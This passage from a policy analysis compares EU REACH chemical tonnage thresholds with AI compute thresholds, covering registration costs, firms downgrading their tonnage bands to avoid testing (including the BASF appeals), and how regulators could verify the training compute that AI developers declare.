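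Developers should not control which results are published. Brundage and colleagues report that companies that give outside assessors access to private information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. If a company could withdraw a model from the sample after a bad result, models on that side of the threshold would look safer than they are.

The sample would also have to be fairly large. If evaluators tested 40 models below the threshold and found none dangerous, the true share of dangerous models could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. With only 10 models, it could be as high as 26%.

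A similar study of chemicals could take a random sample of substances from the 1–10 tonne band, measure people's exposure to them and run the health studies that REACH normally requires only at higher volumes. To limit animal testing, researchers could start with the cell tests and computer predictions that Botham and colleagues recommend for this band. They would then do the same for substances just above 10 tonnes. If harmful substances were about as common just above 10 tonnes as below, the threshold would do little to separate harmful substances from the rest.

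## Whether the cost of evidence stays in proportion

Lawmakers also chose tonnage bands so that firms could afford the evidence they must provide, since a firm that sells more of a substance usually earns more from it and can pay for more studies. But the cost of registering a substance rises in jumps and much more slowly than its volume, not roughly in proportion as this reasoning implies.

### What firms paid in each band

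The most detailed figures by band come from the European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), for which outside consultants asked firms what they had spent on registrations in 2013. Each figure below is one firm's cost for one substance. The last column is the average divided by the smallest tonnage in the band.

| Tonnage band | Answers | Average | Median | Average per tonne at the bottom of the band |
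|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19 | €34,794 | €20,000 | €34,794 |
| 10–100 | 24 | €69,676 | €45,000 | €6,968 |
| 100–1,000 | 86 | €76,848 | €50,000 | €768 |
| 1,000 or more | 43 | €81,364 | €63,886 | €81 |

A firm in the top band paid on average 2.3 times as much as one in the lowest, for at least a hundred times the volume. One likely reason is that high-volume chemicals have more registrants to share the cost and more old studies to draw on. The figures for the lowest band are uncertain, because only 19 firms answered and most low-volume substances did not have to be registered until 2018.

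The cost also depended little on firm size. At 100 to 1,000 tonnes, the median was €50,000 both for large firms and for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Across all the substances they registered in 2013, the median SME spent €122,500 and the median large firm €300,000, although a large firm can easily have a hundred times the turnover.

In *The Consequences of REACH for SMEs*, a study for the European Parliament, Pelkmans, Schrefler and Gubbels (2013) explain that registration costs are a burden on small firms because these firms often make many substances in small amounts, and each substance needs its own registration. The study reprints 2004 estimates of testing costs, spread over ten years, that average €404 per tonne for a firm making 3 tonnes a year, €244 at 30 tonnes, €54 at 300 and €7 at 3,000. Over the ten years, that comes to about €12,000 for the smallest producer and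 €210,000 for the largest, or about 17 times the cost for 1,000 times the volume.

The burden was still modest for most firms. Pelkmans and colleagues cite a 2012 evaluation by the consultancy CSES, which put the direct costs at about 0.1% of yearly turnover, and at 0.5% to 1% in some cases. But SMEs made only 13% of registrations at the first deadline, in 2010, so the early evidence mostly covers large companies.

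### Tests, data sharing and fees

Laboratory tests account for less of the bill than one might expect. The Commission's consultants asked firms to divide up the cost of a typical registration at 100 to 1,000 tonnes:

| Item | Average cost per firm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data sheets, including translation | €15,733 | 20% |
| Tests, payments for other firms' data, and testing proposals | €14,678 | 19% |
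| Preparing the dossier | €12,725 | 17% |
| ECHA's registration fee | €10,560 | 14% |
| Administration of the joint registration | €9,292 | 12% |
| Contact with customers about uses | €7,124 | 9% |
| Chemical safety assessment and report | €6,737 | 9% |

Unfortunately, the survey combines the cost of new tests with payments for existing data. These payments buy a "letter of access", which gives a firm the right to rely on a study that another registrant owns. The firms involved set the price, which is unregulated. Some of the other rows are also weak. For example, only about ten firms gave figures for safety data sheets.

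Pelkmans and colleagues report that many small companies saw ECHA's 2013 fee cut for SMEs as symbolic, because fees were a "minuscule fraction" of their compliance costs. In the survey, fees made up 11% of an SME's registration cost and 19% of a large firm's. These findings may be compatible, because registration is only part of compliance. Firms also have to learn the rules, train staff, question suppliers and sometimes redesign products. The owner of one small British family firm made 17 trips to Brussels in two and a half years to deal with REACH's authorisation procedure. The cost of such trips doesn't depend on how many tonnes a firm sells.

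### Forecast and actual cost

In 2003 the European Commission forecast that the first registration deadline would impose direct costs of about €1.1 billion, at 2011 prices. CSES put the actual figure at about €2.1 billion, according to Pelkmans and colleagues. The Commission had assumed that computer predictions of toxicity would save about €1.3 billion in testing, but they saved almost nothing. It also left out the cost of letters of access.

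The forecast for the 2013 deadline, which covered substances at 100 to 1,000 tonnes, looks better at first. The costs below are totals per substance, summed across its registrants (2.31 on average), and exclude ECHA's fees.

| Cost per substance, 100–1,000 tonnes | Forecast in 2003, at later prices | Estimate from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and information | €135,036 | €33,922 |
| Dossiers, safety assessment and coordination | €38,487 | €82,915 |
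| Safety data sheets | €19,844 | €36,358 |
| Total | €193,367 | €153,195 |

The consultants estimated that firms spent a total of €459 million for the 2013 deadline, compared with a forecast of €583 million. The two totals are close only because firms spent about a quarter of the expected amount on testing and information, but about twice the expected amount on everything else. The consultants warned that their estimate could be well off, because only 86 of the 566 firms in the online survey had given enough detail.

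Firms may have spent little on tests because the data already existed, which would be good news, or because they left studies out. The consultants had evidence only for the second explanation. Germany's environment agency had screened 1,932 dossiers for substances above 1,000 tonnes and judged 58% of them non-compliant, usually on one or two points. Those dossiers came from a higher band, so they do not prove that the 2013 registrants fell short in the same way, but firms may still have to spend some of what they saved.

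For the 2018 deadline, the consultants expected firms at 1 to 10 tonnes to pay €228 million in total, less than the €295 million forecast in 2003. They expected firms at 10 to 100 tonnes to pay up to €1.14 billion, almost twice the original forecast of €581 million, if regulators did not accept more computer predictions and data from similar chemicals in time.

### The jump at 100 tonnes

Averages hide what happens to a firm as it crosses into a new band. Suppose that crossing 100 tonnes obliges a firm to pay for €500,000 of new studies. The charge per tonne is then:

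charge per tonne = cost of the new studies ÷ yearly tonnage

The charge is €5,000 per tonne of annual volume at 100 tonnes and about €500 at 999 tonnes. Spread over ten years, it is €500 a tonne at the bottom of the band and about €50 at the top. The firm owes none of this charge at 99 tonnes, all of it at 100, and nothing more at 101.

The €500,000 figure is illustrative but plausible. A 2020 European Commission review priced some of the environmental studies that can be required at 100 tonnes: €21,218 for the long-term *Daphnia* test, €62,150 for the study of build-up in fish, and €20,759, €60,804 and €55,217 for studies of how a substance breaks down in water, soil and sediment respectively. A firm that needed all five would pay about €220,000, not counting any tests on rats.

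To see why this gives the firm a reason to stop at 99, suppose it earns €1,000 on each tonne and plans ten years ahead, with no allowance for interest. At 99 tonnes a year it earns €990,000. At 120 tonnes it earns €1.2 million, pays €500,000 for studies and keeps €700,000. It has sold 21% more and made less money. It breaks even at 149 tonnes:

break-even tonnage = 99 + cost of the new studies ÷ (profit per tonne × years)

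If demand is between 100 and 148 tonnes, the firm is better off holding its output at 99, and some firms say they have held volumes down for this sort of reason. With a profit of €10,000 a tonne, the break-even point falls to 104 tonnes. The jump in cost at 100 tonnes therefore matters most for cheap chemicals with thin margins, whether or not they are dangerous.

Sharing the cost narrows the gap. If five firms are all above 100 tonnes and split the €500,000 equally, each one breaks even at 109 tonnes. But firms below the threshold don't have to contribute. In its decisions requesting missing data, ECHA tells registrants that they only have to share the cost of information they must submit themselves. If five firms each make 95 tonnes, the first to reach 100 may have to pay for the studies alone, while the second can share the cost with it, so each firm has a reason to wait for another to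 cross first.

The official forecasts suggest that the jump in cost is steepest relative to tonnage at 10 tonnes. The Commission's 2003 figures, adjusted to later prices, give an average cost per substance of about €16,000 at 1 to 10 tonnes, €99,000 at 10 to 100, €193,000 at 100 to 1,000 and €194,000 above that. Dividing each increase by the tonnage at which it starts gives an extra cost of about €8,400 a tonne at the 10-tonne threshold, €940 at 100 tonnes and €1 at 1,000 tonnes. These averages compare different substances, and the largest-volume chemicals already had many studies, so a new substance with no existing data would face a much bigger jump at 1,000 tonnes than €1 a tonne.

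### The review of the lowest band

Article 138 of REACH required the European Commission to consider whether to extend the chemical safety report requirement to the 294 carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants in the 1 to 10 tonne band. The Commission also had to consider whether every firm in that band should supply more data.

In its 2020 review, the Commission estimated that a safety assessment would cost just under €17,000 per substance on average, with a median of about €12,000 and a range from €888 to €293,000. The largest regular item was working out people's exposure in each use, at about €11,500 for a substance registered only in this band. The total for all 294 substances came to just under €5 million, of which manufacturers and importers would pay €3.2 million and the firms that buy the chemicals would pay the rest.

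Small firms would bear little of this. Of the 929 companies affected, 766 were large, and half of the 929 would pay less than about €1,050. The Commission could not estimate how many companies would withdraw a substance rather than pay. Withdrawal is most likely where one firm would have to pay the whole cost.

The benefits are less certain. They come partly from sparing buyers some of the work of their own risk assessments, which the Commission estimated at €1,500 to €3,500 per firm for each use. The Commission divided the €5 million among the 3,952 buyers that would need a new assessment, and found that the savings would cover the cost of the reports if each buyer saved €1,261. It called the measure economically justified because this is below €1,500.

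That comparison favours the measure. To save €1,261 out of €1,500, the report would have to replace 84% of the buyer's assessment, and the buyer would still have to check its own ventilation and working methods. If the assessment costs €2,500, the report would have to replace only about half of it, which is more plausible. These assessment costs were expert estimates.

The Commission also asked how much illness the reports would have to prevent to cover their cost. It valued a premature death at €4.25 million and a case of cancer at €410,000, so preventing two deaths or 13 cancers would be enough. It did not estimate how many of either the reports would prevent. Still, 163 of the 294 substances cause cancer and the total cost is small, so the Commission's conclusion that extending the duty was "highly recommendable" seems reasonable.

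Adding to the data requirements would cost much more. The consultancy RPA modelled five options for doing so, alone and together with the safety report, and summarises the work in *REACH Article 138 1-10 tonnes reviews*. It estimated how many hazardous substances each option would detect, how much disease it might prevent and what it would cost individual firms. RPA presented the results to national authorities in March 2017, but in its 2020 review the Commission left the question of data requirements for later.

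In the 2003 forecast, testing cost about €52,000 more per substance at 10 to 100 tonnes than at 1 to 10. At that rate, extra testing for the 5,744 substances that firms had fully registered only in the lowest band would cost roughly €300 million, about 60 times the cost of the safety reports. For a substance whose only producer makes 5 tonnes a year, it would cost more than €10,000 per tonne of annual output. If a cheap screening test selected 13.5% of the substances for full study, as in the earlier hypothetical example, the total would fall to about €40 million plus the cost of screening.

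Neither change has happened. Both would have fitted into the revision of REACH that the Commission had abandoned by May 2026.

### What compliance costs an AI developer

For AI, there are rough estimates of the cost of training a model just above a compute threshold, but not of the cost of compliance. Jack Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) gives the best-known estimate of the training cost. Clark is an interested party because he co-founded Anthropic, which trains models that these laws cover, but he shows all his arithmetic.

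Clark assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in a fast, low-precision format, that it achieves 40% of this in practice, and that it costs $2 an hour to rent. One chip then performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^25 operations take 3.47 million chip-hours and cost $6.9 million. He added 50% for bugs and failed runs, which brought the total to $10.4 million for 10^25 operations and $104 million for 10^26.

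These figures are now out of date, and they were sensitive to the assumptions even when they were made. Clark put 10^26 operations at $119 million on the older A100 chip, before the allowance for failures, compared with $69 million on the H100. The estimates can be checked against a real training run. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, worth $5.6 million at the same $2 an hour. By the formula for training compute, that run used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the same cost per operation, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $17 million. DeepSeek is also an interested party, and its figure leaves out earlier experiments and salaries.

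Nobody appears to have surveyed AI developers about compliance costs as the European Commission surveyed chemical firms. Developers know what they spend on evaluations, but those that oppose a rule have a reason to quote a high figure, and those that want to look responsible may count safety work they would have done anyway. An outsider can at best ask how large the cost would have to be before it mattered.

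On Clark's training costs, a hypothetical $2 million programme of evaluation, security and paperwork for each model would add 19% to the cost of a run that just reaches 10^25 FLOP, 5% for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and 2% at 10^26 FLOP. As with tonnage, the relative burden is heaviest just above the threshold. It also grows as better chips make computation cheaper. If the price of computation halves, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $5.2 million, and the same programme adds 38%.

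These percentages overstate the burden on a company that spends far more on staff, data and experiments than on its final run. Revenue may be a better comparison. The heavier state duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. For a developer of that size, $2 million is 0.4% of revenue, within the range CSES found for REACH. For a start-up with $20 million in revenue, it is 10%, and the EU's 10^25 threshold has no revenue test that would exempt the company.

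### Tests that firms can share and tests they must repeat

Even at equal cost, a chemical study is usually better value. A firm that needs the fish study can get a quote from a laboratory. If five registrants share the €62,150 cost, each pays about €12,400. The result describes the substance itself, so it remains valid for as long as the method does. After 12 years, other registrants can use the data without paying, so results from the 2010 registrations became free after 2022.

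An AI evaluation has no fixed price, because the result depends on how much effort the testers put in. The results also apply only to the model tested. If a developer finds that its model cannot plan a cyberattack, a rival learns almost nothing about its own model, and the developer has to test again when it releases a successor a few months later. Over ten years, a chemical firm might pay for one 90-day study and an AI developer for twenty rounds of evaluation.

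Developers can share some of the cost of testing AI models, however, because much of it goes into building the test. Suppose a set of cyberattack exercises costs $1.5 million to design and $100,000 to run on each model. One developer working alone pays $1.6 million for its first model. Five developers that share the design pay $400,000 each, and each later model costs $100,000 until the exercises become too easy or leak into the training data. A public institute could build such tests and spare smaller developers the design cost.

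Regulators can also limit repeated work. The EU's code of practice relaxes the requirement for outside evaluators when a new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full process. REACH has a comparable shortcut for chemicals with similar structures. These shortcuts save money but depend on the firm being right about the similarity.

In 2003, officials expected testing to make up 70% of the cost of registering a substance under REACH at 100 to 1,000 tonnes. In the survey, it made up about 22%, and most of the rest went on dossiers, data sheets and negotiations between firms. An AI developer that budgets only for running evaluations may similarly leave out the lawyers, the documentation and the months of staff time spent arranging access for outsiders.

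## Whether firms declare lower bands to avoid testing

A firm that crosses 100 tonnes may owe hundreds of thousands of euros in new studies, so it has a financial reason to register below that threshold. But a low registered tonnage does not prove that a firm is cheating. Suppose a firm holds a registration for 10 to 100 tonnes a year, and therefore has not done the 90-day study. It could have got there in at least four ways:

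- It makes 130 tonnes a year and tells ECHA that it makes 90.
- It used to make 130 tonnes and cut its output to 95 to avoid paying for the studies.
- It held a registration for 100 to 1,000 tonnes until ECHA asked for the missing studies, then moved to the lower band.
- It expected to make 130 tonnes and registered for that amount, but it sold only 60 and later corrected the registration.

Only the false figure of 90 tonnes is under-declaration in the strict sense. Cutting output is legal and reduces how much of the substance can reach people and rivers. Correcting a forecast is also legal, and REACH requires it when the band changes. A move to a lower band after ECHA's request is the hardest case to judge, because an outsider can't tell whether the firm has lost a customer, is correcting an old mistake or wants to avoid paying for the tests.

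### What inspectors found in 2019

ECHA sees the tonnage that a firm declares, while national inspectors can compare it with the firm's own records. ECHA's *REF-7 project report on registration duties* (2020) describes a joint project in which inspectors from 28 countries checked 813 companies in 2019, on site or from documents. The inspectors completed one questionnaire for each substance at each company. Of these 1,420 cases, 1,193 required a registration. In 180 of those 1,193 cases (15%), the company had broken at least one of the duties that the project covered, and in 77 (6.5%) there was no registration at all.

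The inspectors also compared registered tonnage bands with actual ones. They looked at 612 substances with full registrations and checked the band for 576 of them. The band was correct for 528 (92%). For 17 substances (3%), the company belonged in a higher band than it had registered, and for 31 (5%), it belonged in a lower one.

Even if all 17 companies had lied, false declarations would account for only 3% of the bands checked. Some of the 17 were probably careless rather than dishonest, since 408 of the 813 companies had no system for tracking whether their yearly volumes still matched their registrations. Of the 376 that had one, fewer than a third had software that warned them as they approached the top of a band, and a fifth checked their volumes only once a year. A company that adds up its sales every January could pass 100 tonnes in March and not notice for ten months.

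A company that lies to ECHA may also keep misleading records. Inspectors worked with customs officers on 42% of the checks, which gave them outside evidence of imports. Customs records are less useful for substances made and sold inside the EU.

The 3% is also not a reliable estimate for the whole market, because each country chose which companies and substances to inspect. ECHA warns that the results are not necessarily representative. The true share would be lower if inspectors mostly chose companies they already suspected, but it might be higher if they chose companies that were easy to visit.

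Missing registrations were a bigger problem than wrong bands. A company that fails to register avoids all the required studies, while one that registers 130 tonnes as 90 must still provide everything required by Annexes VII and VIII. ECHA thinks the true rate of missing registrations may be above 6.5%, because inspectors did not complete a questionnaire for every case they noticed. Another 75 substances were exempt because the company handled less than a tonne a year. ECHA does not say how many of those were close to the one-tonne limit.

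Written advice was the most common response to a breach of any kind. Inspectors also reported 17 fines and 36 criminal complaints or referrals to prosecutors. ECHA does not list the measures for wrong tonnages separately, but it mentions one company that authorities asked to report the correct figure. If that is the usual consequence, inspections would do little to deter a company that could avoid €300,000 of studies by declaring a lower band.

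### Registrations that are too high

More companies in the 2019 project had registered too high a volume than too low a one, the opposite of what one would expect if most errors were attempts to avoid testing. ChemSec, a Swedish environmental organisation, claimed in 2021 that registered volumes are often too high, although it admitted it was guessing about the companies' motives.

A company might register in a higher band than it currently needs because it expects to grow. For example, if it expects to sell 110 tonnes next year, it may register in the higher band now to avoid updating its dossier in the middle of a busy year. It should then submit testing proposals for the studies due at 100 tonnes, but if it leaves them out, nothing may happen until ECHA examines the dossier, which could be many years later.

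Companies also have little reason to correct a tonnage band that is too high. In a review of its first ten years of dossier evaluation, ECHA noted that registrants lacked incentives to update their dossiers spontaneously. Many did so only after receiving a draft decision or some other prompt from ECHA. A downgrade shortly after a draft decision may therefore be an attempt to avoid a study, or the company may just have looked at the dossier for the first time in years.

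### Twelve days after the draft decision

In two joined appeals, A-006-2020 and A-007-2020, ECHA and the German chemical company BASF argued over whether firms declare lower bands to avoid testing. According to the *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2021), two BASF companies were the only registrants of a zinc compound, each at 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year. ECHA began a compliance check in March 2019 and sent them a draft decision on 27 June. Twelve days later, both companies lowered their registrations to 10 to 100 tonnes a year.

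They told ECHA that they had chosen the higher band because of a positive business forecast. Production had turned out far below 1,000 tonnes, they did not expect it to rise, and they planned to stop making the substance in 2020. This explanation does not establish that production was within the lower band, which ends at 100 tonnes, because a firm making 300 tonnes a year is also far below 1,000. BASF may well have been making less than 100 tonnes.

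ECHA refused to consider the change. In April 2020 it demanded the studies for the higher band, including a test for genetic damage in live rodents, long-term tests on water fleas and fish, and work to identify what the substance breaks down into. This was its normal practice. In a 2019 statement, ECHA had told registrants that they could not downgrade retrospectively to remove requests from a decision. Steptoe, a law firm that advises companies on REACH, quotes the statement in *European Chemicals Agency to consider tonnage downgrades after the draft decision*.

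ECHA made two main arguments in the appeal. The first was that REACH did not let it take a downgrade into account, because Article 50 mentions only a complete stop in production. Under that article, if a firm stops making the substance after receiving a draft decision, its registration lapses and ECHA can ask for nothing more. The second was that if ECHA did take downgrades into account, firms would use them to escape their responsibilities.

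The board rejected both arguments. Article 50 covers firms that stop completely because they lose their registration, which does not happen to a firm that moves down a band, so the fact that the article does not mention downgrades proves nothing. ECHA had also admitted that it accepted downgrades between the start of a check and the draft decision, so its cut-off date was its own choice, made to keep the process efficient. The board allowed ECHA to keep a cut-off date only if it still considered substantial new information that arrived later. A change of band clearly qualified, since it determines which studies a firm must submit.

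ECHA also argued that the information was not really new, because BASF should have updated its dossiers earlier. The board replied that a compliance check is meant to find gaps in the dossier as it stands on the day of ECHA's final decision, not to establish whether the firm broke the rules in previous years.

That reply favours firms. Suppose a firm makes 300 tonnes a year from 2015 to 2024 and never proposes the studies it owes. ECHA checks the dossier in 2025, when demand for the product has genuinely fallen to 80 tonnes. The firm can downgrade and never do the studies, although people had ten years of exposure at the higher volume. A national authority might fine the firm for the earlier breach, but that would not show whether the substance is toxic.

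The board annulled the demands for the higher band in November 2021 and sent the cases back to ECHA. The board held that an agency cannot presume that a firm is trying to avoid its duties just because the downgrade follows a draft decision. ECHA had never examined BASF's explanation, and the board did not decide whether it was true.

Two animal welfare groups, PETA International Science Consortium and Cruelty Free Europe, supported BASF in the case. REACH allows tests on vertebrates only as a last resort, and if BASF no longer owed the studies, the tests would have killed rats and fish unnecessarily. Pressure to accept downgrades therefore comes from animal welfare groups as well as industry.

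### One calendar year's volume

In July 2022, ECHA changed its practice so that it could consider a firm's move to a lower tonnage band until it sent the firm the final decision (*Tonnage band changes may now be taken into account during dossier evaluation*, 2022). A firm that moved down after a draft decision had to prove how much it had made or imported in the preceding calendar year. Once the final decision arrived, the firm had to provide every study the decision required, even if it then cut its volume or stopped production.

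ECHA had already backed down in two disputes. The ECHA Board of Appeal's *Announcement of appeal* (2022) indicates that ECHA corrected a decision that the French company Arkema had appealed against. ECHA also withdrew a decision against the German glassmaker Schott, according to the Board's *Decision of the Chairman of the Board of Appeal* (2022). Steptoe describes the two cases as confirming the 2021 ruling, but they are better evidence that ECHA had accepted it.

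The new practice soon led to another appeal by BASF, A-001-2023. BASF had registered 1,6-dichlorohexane at 100 to 1,000 tonnes in 2013. ECHA sent a draft decision in January 2022. BASF did not comment, and four months later it lowered its registration to 10 to 100 tonnes. ECHA asked for the 2021 volume. BASF supplied it and explained that more than 100 tonnes a year had always gone to one outside customer, which used the substance as a building block for polymers. The customer had now said that its demand would no longer exceed 100 tonnes.

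BASF had still been above 100 tonnes in 2021, so ECHA ignored the downgrade and demanded the studies. At the hearing and in its written arguments, ECHA defended this as a workable rule. Almost any reason a firm gives for moving down can sound commercial, so ECHA looked first at the volume for the previous calendar year. It accepted the downgrade if that volume was in the lower band, whatever the firm's reasons, and rejected it otherwise.

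The board ruled against ECHA again in *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2024). It held that the previous year's volume was relevant, but that ECHA also had to consider the firm's reasons and other production figures, such as those for 2022. ECHA had not examined BASF's account of the lost demand or passed it on to the member states that reviewed the draft. The board added that ECHA had the burden of proving that a downgrade was an abuse.

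The board ruled against BASF on one point, finding that ECHA could still question the downgrade after accepting the updated dossier as complete. BASF had argued that this acceptance, which came within two days of the update, settled the matter. The board reasoned that ECHA's computer-assisted completeness check establishes only that the necessary information is there, not that it is correct.

Another company in the case remained in the higher band. BASF argued that its departure from that band would do no harm because the other company would still have to supply the studies. That may be true for public health, but the other company might have to pay for the studies alone. ECHA raised this problem, and the board did not resolve it.

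### LANXESS and a third BASF case

The German company LANXESS brought a similar appeal (case A-001-2024) over 1,2-dichlorobenzene at the 1,000-tonne threshold. The ECHA Board of Appeal's *Announcement of appeal* (2024) gives LANXESS's side of the case. ECHA sent LANXESS a draft decision in June 2023. LANXESS replied in July that production had been falling continuously, and it moved down from the top band to the band for 100 to 1,000 tonnes. In October ECHA still demanded the extended one-generation study, which is standard at 1,000 tonnes, because LANXESS appeared to have exceeded that threshold in the preceding year.

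In December 2023 LANXESS updated its dossier again to put its 2022 volume in the lower band as well. If the 2022 figure was right, the company could probably have passed ECHA's test by supplying it in July.

Industry guidance suggests that LANXESS won on the main point. Cefic's *Guide for compliance with EU REACH Article 22(1)* (2025) cites its case, together with A-001-2023, for the conclusions that ECHA must assess each downgrade individually and cannot rely on the calendar year alone. This one-line summary from a trade association does not show what the board thought of LANXESS's particular figures.

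In another case, BASF moved its registration for 2,4,4-trimethylpentene to a lower tonnage band 20 days after ECHA sent a draft decision on a testing proposal. ECHA's final decision, in May 2024, still listed BASF among the firms in the higher band. BASF appealed in July. According to another *Announcement of appeal* from the ECHA Board of Appeal (2024), ECHA then removed BASF from the list, and the case closed on 10 September, four weeks after the ruling on 1,6-dichlorohexane.

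The appeals do not establish whether firms were cheating. In both rulings against ECHA, the board annulled the decision because ECHA had failed to investigate, without deciding whether BASF had abused the procedure. The cases are also an unusual sample. Firms whose downgrades ECHA accepted had nothing to appeal, and a firm with a bad explanation might not want to present it at a hearing.

### What counts as a commercial reason

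The board asks whether a downgrade rests on "objective industrial or commercial considerations" or was mainly a response to the draft decision. ECHA can compare the new band with the firm's production in earlier years. A firm that has made 60 tonnes a year since 2015 has an obvious case for leaving the 100–1,000 band, even if it noticed the mistake only when ECHA wrote to it.

The table covers four hypothetical firms. Each has a registration for 100 to 1,000 tonnes and moves to a lower band in July, a month after receiving a draft decision. The last three columns show whether ECHA would take the downgrade into account under its practice before the 2021 ruling, under the calendar-year rule of July 2022, and under the 2024 ruling.

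| Firm's situation | Last year | This year | Before the 2021 ruling | Calendar-year rule | 2024 ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its forecast was always too high | 65 tonnes | 60 tonnes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Its main customer left in March | 240 tonnes | 60 tonnes | No | No | Probably |
| It will stop at 98 tonnes to avoid the studies | 150 tonnes | 98 tonnes | No | No | Unclear |
| Nothing has changed except the registration | 150 tonnes | 150 tonnes | No | No | No, if ECHA can prove abuse |

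The calendar-year rule treats the firm that lost its customer the same as the one still making 150 tonnes, which is hard to defend. It could also be too generous, because a firm that normally makes 150 tonnes would pass after one bad year at 90, even if its output had already recovered. But ECHA could apply the rule with one number, and a firm could know the answer before it asked.

The firm that stops at 98 tonnes is the most difficult case. Its decision is commercial, because the studies would cost more than it could earn on the extra sales, but it would not have made that decision without the draft decision from ECHA. The board contrasts commercial reasons with a reaction to the draft decision, and this firm has both. If ECHA refuses the downgrade, a firm that actually makes 98 tonnes has to pay for studies that a competitor making the same amount does not owe. If ECHA accepts it, a firm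 can wait to see whether anyone checks its dossier before deciding how much to produce.

ECHA also depends on the firm for most of the evidence, including the customer's letter, the production plan and the internal emails about the cost of testing. A firm that wants to keep its lower band will send the letter but probably not the emails. ECHA can ask for documents, and national inspectors can visit, but proving a motive takes far more work than reading a production figure.

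ECHA seems to have responded by asking for more data. An undated copy of its instructions, posted on the chemical information website xixisys, tells firms to supply volumes for both the preceding and the current calendar year. Those figures would help ECHA distinguish the firm that lost its customer in March from the one still on course for 150 tonnes.

Cefic's *Brief Recommendations for Keeping REACH Dossiers Up to Date* (2023) tells members that ECHA can consider a tonnage downgrade before the final decision if it is "well justified", and advises them to keep evidence ready. This is sensible advice, but it would be equally useful to a firm that dishonestly declared a lower band to avoid testing.

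### Firms that really cut their output

Some firms say they have held their volumes down to avoid the cost of moving up a band. These statements show that the thresholds affect production decisions, but not how often, because firms may exaggerate when they complain about regulation, and others may stay just below the 100-tonne threshold without ever mentioning it.

Exact volumes would allow a better test. If thresholds do not influence firms, the number of firms should change smoothly from one tonnage to the next. Suppose 60 firms make 80 to 89 tonnes, 95 make 90 to 99, 20 make 100 to 109 and 50 make 110 to 119. A smooth decline would put about 57 and 53 firms in the two middle groups. The actual counts are about 38 higher just below 100 tonnes and 33 lower just above it, so roughly 35 firms have probably kept their declared volume down because of the threshold.

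ECHA or the national authorities are best placed to do this, because a firm's precise tonnage is normally confidential under REACH. The pattern would not show whether the 35 firms had cut production or given false figures. Inspectors would have to compare a sample of the declarations with sales and production records to find out. They made similar checks in 2019, but recorded only whether each firm's band was right, not how close its tonnage was to a threshold.

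The right policy depends on whether firms really cut production or lied about it. If most of them cut production, stricter inspections would achieve little, because those firms would already be obeying the law. Regulators would instead have to make the jump in cost smaller, for example by spreading the studies over more tonnage bands. If the firms lied, smaller jumps would help a little, but inspections and fines would probably help more.

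### Who checks declared compute

AI developers also declare their own figures. The European Commission can demand the records behind them and fine a developer that supplies misleading information. California, New York and Illinois leave each developer to decide whether its model passes 10^26 operations. The basic report that developers must publish in those states does not include a compute figure, so the public cannot check that decision.

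The EU publishes a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk, but the list does not have to give their training compute. An outsider who thinks a model is missing would have to estimate its training compute from what the developer has said in public.

The two ways of calculating compute provide a partial check on each other. For DeepSeek's V3 model, dividing the formula's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the reported 2.8 million chip-hours gives about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, or about a third of the chip's peak speed in the usual 16-bit format, which is believable for a large training run.

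If DeepSeek had reported half as many tokens to make its compute total look smaller, the implied speed of its chips would have fallen to about a sixth of the peak, and an inspector could have asked why they were so slow. To hide the change, a developer would also have to understate its chip-hours by the same proportion. It could do that if it owned the chips, but if it rented them, the cloud company's bills would show the difference.

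This check establishes only that a developer's figures agree with each other. DeepSeek supplied all of them, and Ansari found that governments have no independent technical means of verifying them. Chemical inspectors have more evidence to use, because making and selling a tonne of solvent involves raw materials, lorries and customers, many of them outside the firm's control.

The best-known public argument over a developer's figures was also about DeepSeek. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek had described training V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version with slower connections for the Chinese market. Both statements could be true, because the number of chips a company owns limits how much computation it could have done but does not show how much went into a particular model.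 At 2.8 million chip-hours, the run would take 2,048 chips about 57 days, while 50,000 chips working at the same efficiency would need just over two days. The argument had no legal consequences, since DeepSeek's figure was far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and was not a declaration to a regulator.

Near a threshold, even an honest estimate can put a developer on the wrong side. The Commission allows a 30% margin, so a developer whose true total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could estimate 9.5 × 10^24 in good faith and not notify the Commission. Another developer could choose assumptions that produce the same figure to avoid the duties. The Commission would have to prove the second developer's intent, and ECHA has the same difficulty with downgrades.

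A late downgrade would be easier to judge for an AI model, however, because the compute used to train a model cannot fall afterwards, whereas BASF's tonnage could fall if its customer ordered less. If a developer told the Commission that its model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, then revised the figure to 9.6 × 10^24 after the Commission asked for its evaluations, it would be claiming that its first calculation was wrong. The Commission could check that claim by asking for the records. A developer could still reduce the compute of an unfinished run, by notifying the Commission of a plan for 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and then stopping early.

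Developers can also stay below a compute threshold by using less of the compute that the law counts, just as a chemical firm can stay in a lower band by making 95 tonnes instead of 130. Making less of the chemical reduces people's potential exposure to it. But a developer may be able to reach similar capability with less counted compute, and the model would then be about as dangerous as it would have been above the threshold. An inspection would find nothing wrong, because the declared figure would be true.

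## Who can change the thresholds, and how fast

If developers can get the same capability from less of the compute that counts toward a threshold, one remedy is to lower the threshold. REACH's tonnage thresholds are in the main articles of the law, so changing them takes new legislation. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is also in an article, but the Act lets the European Commission amend it.

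### The tonnages and the annexes

The European Parliament and Council adopted REACH in December 2006 with the four tonnages in Article 12, and the tonnages have not changed since. To raise the 10-tonne threshold to 20, the Commission would have to propose a new law. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, would both have to agree, and they could change other parts of REACH at the same time. The original law took just over three years from formal proposal to adoption.

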